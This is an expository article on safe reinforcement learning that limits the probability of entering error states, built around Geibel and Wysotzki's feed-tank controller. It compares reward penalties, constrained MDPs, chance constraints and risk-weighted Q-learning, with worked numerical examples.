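# Reinforcement learning with limits on the risk of entering dangerous states

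## What it means for risk to lie in the state

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control a process by trial and error. After each action, the program observes how the process responds and receives a numerical score, and it gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total. Researchers have applied reinforcement learning to games, robots, data centre cooling and medical treatment. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) calls safety an essential requirement for real-world use, and safe reinforcement learning is the part of the field that addresses this requirement. One line of work within it defines danger by the state of the process, such as a tank overflowing, a reactor overheating or a drone touching a wall. The task is then to find behaviour that scores well while avoiding such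 states, or at least keeping the chance of reaching them below a limit chosen by the user.

### A tank and its controller

A feed tank illustrates these terms. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2011; first published in 2005) takes the example from chemical process control. The tank feeds a distillation column, which separates two substances. Liquid flows in at a randomly varying rate, and a controller decides how fast it flows out. The column works best with a steady feed of 0.8, in the example's units. The tank's level starts at 0.4 and must stay between 0.25 and 0.75 for sixteen time steps, so that the tank neither runs low nor overfills.

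The *state* is the description of the process at a given moment, here the time step and the current level. (A fuller version of the task adds the concentrations of the two substances.) The *action* is what the controller does in that state, here the choice of one of 21 outflow rates between 0.55 and 1.05. A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each state, possibly at random. After each action the level $y$ changes by a tenth of the difference between inflow and outflow:

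$$y_{t+1} = y_t + 0.1\,(\text{inflow}_t - \text{outflow}_t)$$

The *reward* is the score for a single step. Geibel and Wysotzki set it to $-(u-0.8)^2$, where $u$ is the outflow, so the best possible reward is zero and every departure from the column's preferred feed costs something. The level does not appear in it. The *return* is the sum of the rewards $r_t$ over an episode, that is, over one complete run of the process:

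$$R = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the *discount factor*. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now, and at $\gamma = 1$ all rewards count equally. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual choice as 1 for runs of fixed length, such as the tank's, and less than 1 for runs without an end, where the sum of rewards might otherwise grow without bound. Because of chance, the same policy can produce different returns on different runs. The *value function* $V^\pi(x)$ is the average return of a policy $\pi$ when the process starts in state $x$. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest value.

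In the tank, reward and safety soon conflict. The average inflow is 1.8 at the start, drops to 0.2 in the second half of the episode and climbs back to 1.2 at the end. If the controller holds the outflow at 0.8 throughout, every reward is zero, which is the highest possible. But even if the inflow follows its average exactly, the level goes from 0.4 to 0.5, 0.6, 0.67 and 0.74 in the first four steps. The level is then only 0.01 below the upper limit, and the real inflow fluctuates. A more careful controller would let out more than 0.8 early on and accept the lower reward.

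The usual theory also relies on the *Markov property*, which means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. A process with states, actions, rewards and this property is a *Markov decision process*. Whether the property holds depends on what the state includes, and a state can contain enough information to predict the reward but not the danger. For example, a controller may have a clock but no level gauge. Its rewards depend only on the outflow, so they raise no difficulty. But several steps of very low outflow make an overfull tank more likely, and the clock does not record them. Geibel and Wysotzki restore the Markov property in this case by adding the past actions to the state. Even a gauge is not quite enough in their example, because inflows in neighbouring steps are strongly correlated, so earlier levels still carry some information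 about the next inflow.

### Error states and the risk of a policy

An *error state* is a state that the process must not enter. For the tank, that means any state with a level below 0.25 or above 0.75. Geibel and Wysotzki write $\Phi$ for the set of error states and end the episode as soon as the process reaches one. The *risk* of a policy $\pi$ from a starting state $x$ is the probability that the process ever enters an error state while $\pi$ controls it:

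$$\rho^\pi(x) = P\big(x_i \in \Phi \text{ for some } i \;\big|\; x_0 = x\big)$$

Because of the word "ever", a single step at 0.76 counts as much as a flood, and a second crossing adds nothing to the first. This definition suits an explosion better than slow corrosion, where the harm builds up with time spent outside the limits.

The user sets a *risk threshold* $\omega$, the largest acceptable risk, and a policy is *feasible* if its risk does not exceed $\omega$. With $\omega = 0.05$, a feasible policy may violate the limits in one run out of twenty. The aim is to find the feasible policy with the highest value, which is usually not the one with the lowest risk. If the inflow is too erratic or $\omega$ is too small, there may be no feasible policy.

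Geibel's *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk* (2001) had already defined risk this way, using the term "fatal states" instead of "error states". *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) adopted the definition and explicitly stated that an episode that reaches an error state ends with damage or injury to the learning system or to something outside it.

Some states are not error states themselves but lead to one whatever the policy does. If a tank's inflow is 1.8 and its outflow is already at its maximum of 1.05, the level rises by 0.075 in a single step. A tank at 0.70 is then still within its limits but can no longer avoid an error state. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) treats this as the central difficulty of safety as a constraint on states, because forbidding only the failures themselves is not enough. The definition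 of risk already covers these states, since every policy that starts from one has a risk of 1.

### Yield and explosions

In finance, and in most of the work on risk that Geibel and Wysotzki found in their own field, "risk" refers to how widely the return varies, or how bad it is at its worst, rather than to the danger of entering certain states. This makes sense for an investor, who cares only about the return. Wachi and colleagues list a formulation that caps the variance of the return, which they too recommend mainly for financial applications.

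Geibel and Wysotzki give the example of a chemical plant that may explode if its temperature or pressure passes some threshold. The return is the plant's yield. One could subtract a large penalty from the yield whenever the plant explodes, then maximise the return as usual. They consider this inappropriate when human lives are at stake. They also object on practical grounds that training a policy this way doesn't show how likely an explosion still is.

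The moral part of this argument is weaker than it looks. Any $\omega$ above zero also accepts some chance of an explosion for the sake of yield, which implies an exchange rate between the two whether or not anyone writes it down. The practical part is stronger. A plant operator can defend a limit of "at most one run in a thousand" to a regulator, who can check it, but both would find a penalty of 5,000 reward points much harder to use.

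A dangerous state may also have no effect on the returns. In Geibel and Wysotzki's tank experiment, the reward depends only on the outflow, so the returns may be steady while the level exceeds the limit. Considering the spread of returns does not help to avoid this kind of danger.

The state-based sense of risk has since become common. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a mapping of the literature, classified the sources of risk that researchers had built into their problems. It found 36 sources of the type "hazard states" and 32 of the type "death states", in which the task ends in failure, compared with 10 that concerned the variance of the immediate reward.

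### Two ways to write the limit down

A *chance constraint* is a requirement that a condition hold with at least a given probability. For the tank it reads:

$$P\big(0.25 \le y_t \le 0.75 \text{ for all } t = 1,\dots,16\big) \ge 1-\omega$$

This constraint is *joint* because it covers all time steps together, and it amounts to requiring that the risk from the starting state not exceed $\omega$. A separate constraint for each step is much weaker. If the level is within its limits with probability 0.99 at each of the sixteen steps, the probability of at least one violation during the run can still be as high as 16 per cent. Chance constraints can also apply to accumulated quantities instead of single states. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) limits the probability that a running total of costs passes a threshold, which would fit the corrosion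 case.

A *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP, works with averages. Each step produces a reward $r_t$ and also a *safety cost* $c_t$, a separate signal that records unsafe steps, often 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. The problem is to maximise the expected return while the expected total safety cost stays within a *cost budget* $d$:

$$\max_\pi \; E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

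There can be several such costs, each with its own budget. Bloor and colleagues give the example of a reactor with a maximum temperature, where the safety cost is high whenever the next state is too hot. They point out that the constraint limits only the average over many episodes, so individual violations can still occur. With the right choice of safety cost, the risk $\rho$ is an expected total cost, so Geibel and Wysotzki can present their problem as a CMDP. However, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) stress in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a budget on expected cost and a limit on probability are not equivalent in general.

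Two signals are used instead of one because people know their requirements but not the penalties that would produce them. *Position* (2025), which makes this case for deep learning in general, observes that a fixed penalty coefficient sets the trade-off between objective and constraint, but not the level the constraint reaches. Someone who wants at most 5 per cent of runs to violate the limits would have to guess a coefficient, train, measure, and guess again. A change in the reward can also make the coefficient wrong. If the operators of the column decide that a steady feed matters twice as much and double its reward, the same penalty produces less caution than before, whereas the budget of a CMDP still sets the same limit. *Position* accepts that penalties may suit soft preferences and objects to them only when a requirement is non-negotiable.

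### Three questions to ask of a safe controller

Researchers use the word "safe" for very different guarantees, so it helps to ask what the limit applies to, when it must hold, and what enforces it.

The limit may apply to an average, to a probability or to every step. For the tank, the limit might be an average of half an out-of-range step per run, or violations in no more than 5 per cent of runs. A *state-wise constraint* must hold at every time step, so the tank's level would never leave its range. Bloor and colleagues consider limits in expectation "typically insufficient for most engineering systems". Wachi and colleagues note that the reward is usually lower under stricter limits. A limit at every step can still allow individual violations if it bounds only the *expected* safety cost, as one formulation in their survey does. Another formulation requires the cost to stay below its threshold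 at each step with probability 1.

A limit on risk may have to hold during learning or only afterwards. A program that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, and an overfull tank is harmless in a simulator but not in a real plant. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, described training mostly or entirely in simulation as typical, but expected a shift towards training in the real world, partly because human interaction is hard to simulate. The learner would then need *safe exploration*, which means gathering experience without entering error states. This is harder to achieve than safety after training. According to *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), methods that keep each step safe only after training often need little prior knowledge, while safety during training typically rests on strong assumptions,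 such as known or stable dynamics or a safe controller to start from.

The policy may itself have learned to stay within the limits, or a separate component, a *safety filter*, may enforce them by checking each proposed action and replacing any that would lead out of the safe set. A filter on the tank would overrule a low outflow when the level is close to 0.75. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) also describes a variant that offers the learner only safe actions to choose from. Both versions need a model that covers everything in the process that is relevant to safety, and without such a model they cannot guarantee safety. Mestres and colleagues add that a filter can make the combined system safe without finding the best policy under the constraint. The policy may therefore be quite unsafe if the filter is switched off.

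Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. For instance, the method of Mestres and colleagues limits an average or a probability and works through the policy alone, yet it is still designed to stay within the limit throughout training, up to estimation error.

### Four approaches and a rival

The simplest way to handle state risk is to subtract a penalty from the reward when the process enters an error state. Geibel and Wysotzki instead bound the probability of ever entering one, and look for the best policy within that bound. CMDP methods bound the expected total safety cost of an episode. State-wise methods enforce the limits at every step, often with a safety filter. The alternative is to define risk only by the returns, so that a policy is risky when its returns vary widely or the worst of them are very bad.

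## Penalising dangerous states in the reward

The designer changes only the reward, adding a penalty $p$ for entering an error state, and then runs any reinforcement learning algorithm that maximises a return. For the feed tank, that might mean subtracting 10 as soon as the level leaves its range. The learner needs no signal besides the reward. *Position* argues against fixed penalties but acknowledges that they fit into standard training and add little computation to each step.

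In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) defend this approach on principle, appealing to the "reward hypothesis" that any goal amounts to maximising a sum of rewards. If that is right, a learner that keeps crashing needs a better-designed reward rather than a separate safety cost.

### When a penalty is enough

Practitioners have mostly chosen the size of the penalty by trial and error. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani and colleagues consider problems where the goal is to earn as much reward as possible with zero risk. They prove that for any penalty above some finite threshold, every optimal policy of the penalised problem avoids failure wherever possible and earns as much as any safe policy can.

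The proof uses the *viability kernel*, the set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. Outside the kernel, failure is certain, so raising the penalty $p$ lowers the value of those states without limit. Inside it, a safe policy never incurs the penalty, so the value of these states has a lower bound that does not depend on $p$. Once $p is large enough, every state outside the kernel has a lower value than every state inside it, so no optimal policy leaves the kernel. Raising $p$ further does not harm optimality, because a policy that never fails has the same return whether the penalty is 200 or 2,000.

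The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded and that, once failure is unavoidable, it arrives within some fixed time whatever the controller does. A deterministic system with finitely many states always meets the second condition, but in continuous time the condition excludes the smooth (Lipschitz) equations that engineers often use. The theorem also concerns exact optimal policies, and Massiani and colleagues leave open whether it holds when a neural network approximates the values, because an error in the values of states outside the kernel can then cause errors in the values of states inside it.

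The most important assumption is that the dynamics are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. Massiani and colleagues expect the theorem to extend to random disturbances if there is a set of states in which a controller can keep the process regardless of the disturbance. If no such set exists, they expect penalties to harm optimality and recommend a bound on risk instead. The feed tank may well have no such set. Geibel and Wysotzki took it from work that assumed normally distributed inflows, and a normal distribution has no upper limit, so no controller can rule out an overflow. Every policy then sometimes incurs the penalty, and each increase in the penalty makes the learner more cautious.

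Even in the deterministic case, the smallest sufficient penalty usually can't be calculated in practice. Its formula contains the longest possible time to failure and the lowest value inside the viability kernel, and an engineer who knew the kernel could forbid the actions that leave it instead. The formula still shows what makes a penalty too small. In one example, a robot receives a reward of $-1$ per unit of time on a shelf and $+1$ per unit of time while it falls, until it hits the floor and breaks. With the settings that Massiani and colleagues plot, the smallest sufficient penalty is about 4.4 if the fall lasts one unit of time and about 295 if it lasts five. The growth is exponential because discounting shrinks a penalty that arrives late. It therefore helps to penalise the earliest state from which failure is certain, instead of waiting for the crash.

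The penalty needed also depends on the other rewards. In a second example, a simplified satellite must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When only the target orbit earned a reward, any penalty above zero was enough. When the designers rewarded the satellite for being near the right height, whatever its speed, some states from which failure was already unavoidable also earned rewards of 1, and the penalty had to rise to 111. A reward that discouraged high speeds required a penalty of 136.

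Soft actor-critic and related algorithms, which are popular, weaken the guarantee further. They add a bonus for entropy, or randomness in the choice of action, which helps the learner explore. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) point out in *Viability of Future Actions* that the optimal policy then gives every action some probability, including the unsafe ones, so no finite penalty reproduces the safe policy exactly. A large enough penalty does make the most likely action in each state safe, and engineers often deploy only that action after training. But the penalty has to grow with the entropy bonus, or the bonus eventually outweighs it.

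### How large the penalty must be

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) derive an explicit bound from the same comparison. They also assume deterministic dynamics, but in their setting a process that enters an error state stays there for ever and incurs a penalty of $C$ at every step. They assume that an unsafe action leads to an error state within $H$ steps whatever the controller does next, that after a safe action some policy can avoid error states for ever, and that all other rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$.

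At best, the unsafe action earns $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps before the charges begin:

$$\frac{1-\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}\,r_{\max}\;-\;\frac{\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}\,C$$

At worst, the safe action earns $r_{\min}$ at every step, which adds up to $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. An optimal policy will always prefer the safe action if the first total is smaller than the second. Multiplying both by $1-\gamma$ and solving for $C$ gives

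$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^H}-r_{\max}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, $C$ must exceed about 0.11 for $H=10$ and 1.73 for $H=100$. These values are small only because the penalty repeats at every later step. The equivalent one-off penalties, $C/(1-\gamma)$, are about 10.6 and 173. For $H=10$, ten steps of full reward total about 9.6 after discounting, which matches the discounted size of a 10.6 penalty applied ten steps from now.

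The bound compares the best possible outcome of an unsafe action with the worst possible outcome of a safe one, so a smaller penalty is often enough. It is useful because a program can calculate it. The algorithm of Thomas and colleagues recomputes $C$ from the smallest and largest rewards seen so far. It also learns a model of the process and uses it to simulate ten steps ahead, so the learner can encounter some penalties in the model before it encounters them in the environment. When Thomas and colleagues fixed $C$ by hand instead, larger values led to fewer violations on simulated robots, but rewards rose more slowly.

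They also sketch an extension to random dynamics, but it does not work as written. It is meant to make every action with risk at least $p_0$ worse than every action with lower risk. By their own remark, their lower bound on the probability of failing within $H$ steps after a risky action is at most $p_0$. With rewards between 0 and 1, no positive $C$ then satisfies their condition. It is hard to see how one could, because an action with risk just above $p_0$ incurs almost the same expected penalty as one just below it, and a slightly higher reward can make up the difference.

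### Learning the penalty

Nangue Tasse and colleagues allow for randomness from the start, but they change the goal. They call a policy safe if it makes the probability of ending in an error state as small as possible, whatever that probability turns out to be. Their *Minmax penalty* is meant to be the mildest penalty that guarantees such a policy. It applies to tasks that end when the learner reaches either a goal or an error state, without discounting. The reward for entering an error state must be below

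$$\bar R=\min\left\{R_{\min},\;(R_{\min}-R_{\max})\frac{D}{K}\right\}$$

where $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest rewards. $D$, the *diameter*, is the largest expected number of steps before the task ends, over all starting states and all policies that are sure to finish. $K$, the *controllability*, measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. A riskier policy can gain at most $(R_{\max}-R_{\min})D$ in other rewards, and its chance of paying the penalty is higher by at least $K$, so the penalty times $K$ has to outweigh that gain. With rewards between $-1$ and 0, a diameter of 50 and a controllability of 0.1, the penalty is 500.

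$K$ is defined as the smallest difference in safety between any two policies, but two different routes to the goal may be equally safe, which makes $K$ zero and the penalty infinite. Comparing only policies that differ in safety can fix this. The claim that any milder penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe is harder to fix, because if the safe exit is also the nearest one and every step has a negative reward, a learner will take that exit even with no penalty for danger. The formula is better read as a sufficient penalty than as the exact minimum.

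Nobody could compute $D$ and $K$ for a realistic task, since both depend on all possible policies. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore estimate the penalty during training. Their algorithm records the lowest and highest rewards seen so far, and the lowest and highest values that the learner has assigned to any state. It subtracts the highest value from the lowest, then uses either the result or the lowest reward, whichever is lower, as the reward for entering an error state. This estimate leaves out $K$, which amounts to setting it to 1, the correct value for a deterministic task. In a task with random outcomes, they rely on the learner entering error states to correct the estimate, because each entry lowers the value estimates and so makes the next penalty larger.

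They tested this on a small grid with a goal and a patch of lava, where a random action replaced the chosen one a quarter of the time. Among fixed penalties between 0 and 5, small ones produced unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning, while the learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed reasonably well. When they made random actions more frequent, the algorithm arrived at a larger penalty and the learner took longer detours, but it still failed more often because it started right next to the lava.

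The method does not let users set a risk threshold. A user who would accept one violation in twenty runs still gets the most cautious policy available, however much reward is lost. The method also treats all error states as equally bad, although Nangue Tasse and colleagues suggest scaling the penalty for lesser harms.

### What a penalty leaves unknown

Geibel and Wysotzki's practical objection was that a penalty does not reveal the risk it produces. This is true, but a penalty does imply a limit on the risk if some policy has none. Let $V_{\max}$ be the highest value of any policy when there is no penalty, and $V_{\text{safe}}$ the highest value of a zero-risk policy. An optimal policy for the penalised task must score at least $V_{\text{safe}}$, so $V_{\max}-p\rho\ge V_{\text{safe}}$, and therefore

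$$\rho\le\frac{V_{\max}-V_{\text{safe}}}{p}$$

A penalty of $(V_{\max}-V_{\text{safe}})/\omega$ is thus enough to meet the risk threshold. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar bound for limits on accumulated cost. It adds the cost so far to the state, so that the learner can tell how close it is to the limit, and applies the penalty once the total exceeds the limit. For a variant with constant penalties, it also shows that each penalty yields the best policy for *some* risk level, though the user cannot choose that level beforehand.

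With a simulator, the user can also measure the risk of a finished policy. If the true risk is 5 per cent, a thousand test runs will usually give an estimate within about 1.4 percentage points. If the estimated risk is too high, the user has to guess a new coefficient and train again, which can be slow. In an example from *Position*, the task was to set half of a neural network's parameters to zero, and a systematic search for the right coefficient took seven training runs. On accountability, *Position* points out that an engineer who raises $\omega$ from 0.05 to 0.1 has visibly relaxed a safety requirement, while halving a penalty can have a similar effect and pass for routine tuning.

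Users could avoid the search by choosing an enormous penalty, but learning would suffer. The theorem that larger penalties do no harm applies to the optimal policy, not to the process of finding it. Suppose that typical returns are around 10, the penalty is 500, and one run in a hundred ends in an error state. The rare penalties alone give the return a standard deviation of about 50. A learner would then need some 2,500 runs to estimate the average return of a single policy to within about 1, and it has to compare many policies. *CSPO* (2026) notes that large penalty coefficients can amplify the variance of the gradients used to train a deep network and can make its behaviour overly conservative. Massiani and colleagues warn that large penalties can also cause poor exploration and numerical trouble, and suggest the smallest penalty that suffices.

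### Weighting the return against the risk

The alternative proposed by Geibel and Wysotzki looks quite different at first. They estimate the value $V^\pi$ and the risk $\rho^\pi$ separately and look for the policy that maximises

$$\xi V^\pi(x)-\rho^\pi(x)$$

for some weight $\xi\ge 0$. At $\xi=0$ only the risk counts, and as $\xi$ grows the return matters more. For any $\xi$ above zero, dividing by $\xi$ does not change which policy is best, and it turns the expression into $V^\pi(x)-\rho^\pi(x)/\xi$. A penalty $p$ on entering an error state lowers the expected return by $p\rho^\pi(x)$, provided there is no discounting. The two are therefore the same when $p=1/\xi$, so that a weight of 0.01 corresponds to a penalty of 100.

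Discounting reduces the penalty more the later it arrives. The equivalence then holds only if the risk is discounted at the same rate, which is why Geibel and Wysotzki state it for equal discount factors. The undiscounted risk counts early and late errors equally, which no constant penalty can do when later rewards are discounted.

Their method adds a running estimate of the risk, which lets the program adjust the weight until the risk reaches $\omega$. This addresses the objection that a penalty leaves the risk unknown. It does not enlarge the set of policies the learner can find, because every policy that is optimal for some positive weight is also optimal for some penalty.

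### A policy that no penalty selects

That set can leave out the policy the user wants. Imagine a plant with three deterministic policies and a risk threshold of 0.1. The idle policy has no risk and no value. The cautious policy has a risk of 0.05 and a value of 3, and the bold policy has a risk of 0.2 and a value of 20. The bold policy is too dangerous, so the cautious one is the best feasible choice. Without discounting, a penalty $p$ gives each policy a score of its value minus $p$ times its risk:

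| Penalty | Idle | Cautious | Bold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 0 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 150 | 0 | −4.5 | −10 |

The cautious policy beats the idle one only if the penalty is below 60, and it beats the bold one only if the penalty is above about 113, so no penalty makes the cautious policy the best. Below 100 the learner chooses the bold policy and breaks the risk limit, and above 100 it chooses the idle policy, which does nothing useful. The risk bound derived earlier gives a penalty of $20/0.1=200$, which is safe but also leads to the idle policy. Adjusting the weight $\xi$ step by step does not help either, because the best policy jumps from idle to bold at $\xi=0.01$.

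On a graph of value against risk, the cautious policy lies below the straight line between the other two, which passes through a value of 5 at a risk of 0.05. Weighted sums cannot find it, because they only find policies on the upper edge, where a string stretched over the points would touch. *Position* proves that the same failure occurs in a continuous problem, where every coefficient gives a policy that either violates the limit or is needlessly cautious. It adds that checking in advance for such a dip below the line would require solving the constrained problem first.

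Penalising only the amount by which a policy's risk exceeds 0.1 does select the cautious policy, and *Position* explicitly exempts this form of penalty from its criticism. The idle and cautious policies keep their values of 0 and 3, while the bold policy drops below 3 once the penalty exceeds 170. But this penalty depends on the risk of the whole policy, which cannot be determined from any single step. An ordinary algorithm therefore cannot use it as a change to the reward, so the method loses its main attraction.

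### Tossing a coin

If the plant may choose its policy at random, it can do much better than the cautious policy. Before each run, the controller tosses a fair coin and follows the idle policy on heads and the bold one on tails. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives the general rule that a mixture's return is the weighted average of its parts' returns, and the same holds for risk. The coin toss therefore has a risk of exactly 0.1 and a value of 10, more than three times the cautious policy's value. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and Whiteson, 2014) treats the type of policy allowed as one of the factors that determine what counts as a solution. In this example, the cautious policy matters only if the plant may not choose its policy at random.

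However, no penalty makes the coin toss the only optimal policy. At a penalty of 100, the idle policy, the bold policy and every mixture of the two, including the coin toss, score zero. Massiani and colleagues show the same problem with a smaller example, in which the controller can either stay put for no reward or collect a reward of 1 and fail. The best policy within their limit takes the reward with probability 0.1. The only penalty that makes this policy optimal also makes every other policy optimal, including the one that always fails. They conclude that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks that allow some risk.

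Whether the coin toss is acceptable depends on the purpose of the limit. If the limit is meant to keep down the number of accidents over hundreds of runs, there is little to object to, since one run in ten will fail on average and the plant will produce far more. An operator responsible for the people on a particular shift would see it differently. Once the coin has landed tails, the operator knows that today's run has a risk of 0.2, twice the limit, and that the plant could still switch to the idle policy. After an accident, it would be hard to justify continuing on the grounds that the limit had been met before the toss. Random inflows also make some runs more dangerous than others, but the plant cannot control them. If the limit is meant to protect people in each run, the cautious policy seems closer to what the user meant.

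Random policies are also less predictable, which is one of Geibel and Wysotzki's reasons for considering only deterministic ones. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. Geibel and Wysotzki cite a result that, with one constraint, equal discount factors and a fixed starting state, some optimal policy chooses at random in at most one state. Still, requiring a deterministic policy makes the problem harder. Finding the best random policy under a limit on expected cost is tractable, but finding the best deterministic one is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. *Deterministic Policies* offers an efficient approximation method for a broad class of constraints, but the method works on the constraint directly instead of through a penalty.

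## Limiting the probability of ever reaching an error state

Geibel, and later Geibel and Wysotzki, leave the reward unchanged and look for the feasible policy with the highest value. If runs can start in several states, they average the value over those states but require the risk from each one to stay within $\omega$, so a low risk from one state cannot offset a high risk from another.

### Risk as an expected total cost

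Reinforcement learning algorithms estimate expected sums, whereas the risk is the probability of an event. Geibel and Wysotzki connect the two by adding a second signal $\bar r_t$ next to the reward, and an extra state $\eta$ in which every finished run comes to rest. The signal is 1 on the step from an error state to $\eta$, and 0 on every other step. They then prove that

$$\rho^\pi(x)=E\Big[\sum_t \bar r_t \;\Big|\; x_0=x\Big]$$

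If a run never enters an error state, every $\bar r_t$ is 0 and so is the total. If it does enter one, the next step takes it to $\eta$ at a cost of 1. It stays there and pays nothing more, so the total is exactly 1. The total $\bar R$ can therefore only be 0 or 1, and the expectation of such a quantity is the probability that it equals 1:

$$E[\bar R]=0\cdot P(\bar R=0)+1\cdot P(\bar R=1)=P(\text{the run enters an error state})=\rho^\pi(x)$$

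A run incurs the cost when it leaves an error state, not when it enters one, so a run that starts in an error state also incurs the cost and has a risk of 1.

The proof depends on the run ending at the first error. Suppose instead that runs continue after an error, and that in 5 per cent of them a tank overflows and its level stays too high for four steps. If each of those steps adds 1 to the sum, the expected sum is 0.2, four times the risk. The sum must also be undiscounted, so that late errors count in full.

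*Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) handles processes that cannot stop at their first error by adding one bit to the state. The bit starts at 1, changes to 0 when the process first leaves the safe set, and stays at 0 however many violations follow. Its expected value at the end of the run is the probability that the whole run was safe.

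Writing the risk as a sum also gives it a recursion. In an ordinary state, the risk is the average of the risks of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\rho^\pi(x)=\sum_{x'}P\big(x'\mid x,\pi(x)\big)\,\rho^\pi(x')$$

The probability of ever reaching an error state is 1 in an error state and 0 in a state where the run ends harmlessly. This probability and the value function satisfy recursions of the same form, so a program can learn both from experience, without a model of the process.

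### Learning value and risk side by side

The algorithm of Geibel and Wysotzki builds on Q-learning, a standard method that estimates, for each state $x$ and action $u$, the return from taking $u$ in $x$ and then continuing with the best actions known so far. Their version keeps two estimates, $Q(x,u)$ for the return and $\bar Q(x,u)$ for the risk. After a step from $x$ to $x'$ it corrects both:

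$$Q(x,u)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(x,u)+\alpha\,\big(r+\gamma\,Q(x',u^*)\big)$$

$$\bar Q(x,u)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,\bar Q(x,u)+\alpha\,\big(\bar r+\bar Q(x',u^*)\big)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The action $u^*$ has the highest $\xi Q-\bar Q$ in the next state, with ties broken in favor of the higher $Q$. Both updates use the same $u^*$ so that $Q$ and $\bar Q$ describe the value and risk of the same policy.

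Learning starts at $\xi=0$, where the reward only breaks ties, and the program searches for the policy with the lowest risk. If that policy's risk exceeds $\omega$ from some starting state, the user has to accept more risk or change the plant. Otherwise, the program raises $\xi$ by a small step, resets the learning rate and continues from its current estimates. It repeats this until the risk from some starting state exceeds $\omega$. The largest weight that keeps the risk within $\omega$ gives the reward as much influence as possible, and the user never has to choose $\xi$.

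Each round maximises a weighted sum, so the search can only find policies that are optimal for some weight. Estimation errors also affect the search. On the feed tank, the learned risk and value did not rise smoothly with the weight $\xi$, and Geibel and Wysotzki got better results by choosing the policy with the highest value among those within the risk limit than by choosing the one with the largest $\xi$.

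### A grid with eleven error states

Geibel and Wysotzki first tried the algorithm on a grid of 6 by 6 cells. The eleven cells in the left column and bottom row are error states. One goal is next to them, at (2,2), and the other is in the opposite corner, at (6,6). The learner chooses to move up, down, left or right, but with probability 0.21 it slips in one of the other three directions. Reaching a goal earns a reward of 1, and all other rewards are 0. Because $\gamma=0.9$, reaching a goal sooner is worth more. The risk threshold of 0.13 applies to all 25 cells outside the error states.

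From cell (3,3), the near goal is two moves away and the far goal is six. Without slips, the near goal would be worth 0.9 after discounting and the far goal about 0.59. The minimum-risk policy still heads for the far goal because it ignores the reward. Its mean value over the 25 cells is 0.442, and its risk is below 0.13 in every cell.

The maximum-value policy reaches a mean value of 0.46 but exceeds the risk limit in cells (5,2) and (2,5). From (5,2), the direct route to the near goal takes three moves along the row beside the error states. Each move has a 0.07 chance of slipping into an error state, for a total risk of roughly 0.2. Moving up first, away from the edge, reduces the risk to about 0.09.

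The algorithm stopped at $\xi=0.64$. At that weight, an action that adds 0.1 to the value is allowed to add up to 0.064 to the risk. The resulting policy lies between the two extremes and keeps all 25 cells within the limit, so the two dangerous cells become acceptable starting points. Geibel and Wysotzki do not report its mean value, but if it does at least as well as the minimum-risk policy, it falls short of the maximum by at most about 0.018, or 4 per cent. The grid illustrates the method clearly but is an easy test, since a user who took the most cautious policy would have lost almost no value.

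### Where the method lacks guarantees

Geibel and Wysotzki can guarantee convergence to the best policy for the weighted sum if the weight is fixed, the number of states is finite, and reward and risk have the same discount factor. The true risk is undiscounted, so the rewards must be undiscounted too, and runs must either be certain to end or carry an infinite penalty if they don't. The guarantee doesn't cover the grid, because its rewards are discounted and its risk is not.

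Unequal discounting is a problem because it makes the right trade-off change during a run. Seen from the start, a reward collected after $t$ steps counts only $\gamma^t$ times its size, while an error counts in full whenever it happens. A controller that reaches a cell at step $t$ should therefore compare $\xi\gamma^tV$ with $\rho$. At $\gamma=0.9$, the weight on value falls to about a third of $\xi$ after ten steps, so a gamble worth taking early in the run may not be worth taking later in the same cell. The policies that Geibel and Wysotzki consider ignore the time step and apply the full $\xi$ on every visit. When a process can return to earlier states, changing the action in one state alters the estimates in others. The new estimates can lead the learner to reverse the change, and it may switch back and forth indefinitely.

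On the grid, learning settled, which Geibel and Wysotzki attribute to the shrinking learning rate. This is weak evidence that oscillation did little harm here, since a learning rate close to zero would freeze almost any estimates. They also ran a version that discounted the risk during learning but used the true risk to decide when to stop raising $\xi$. This version reached the same policy, which is better evidence.

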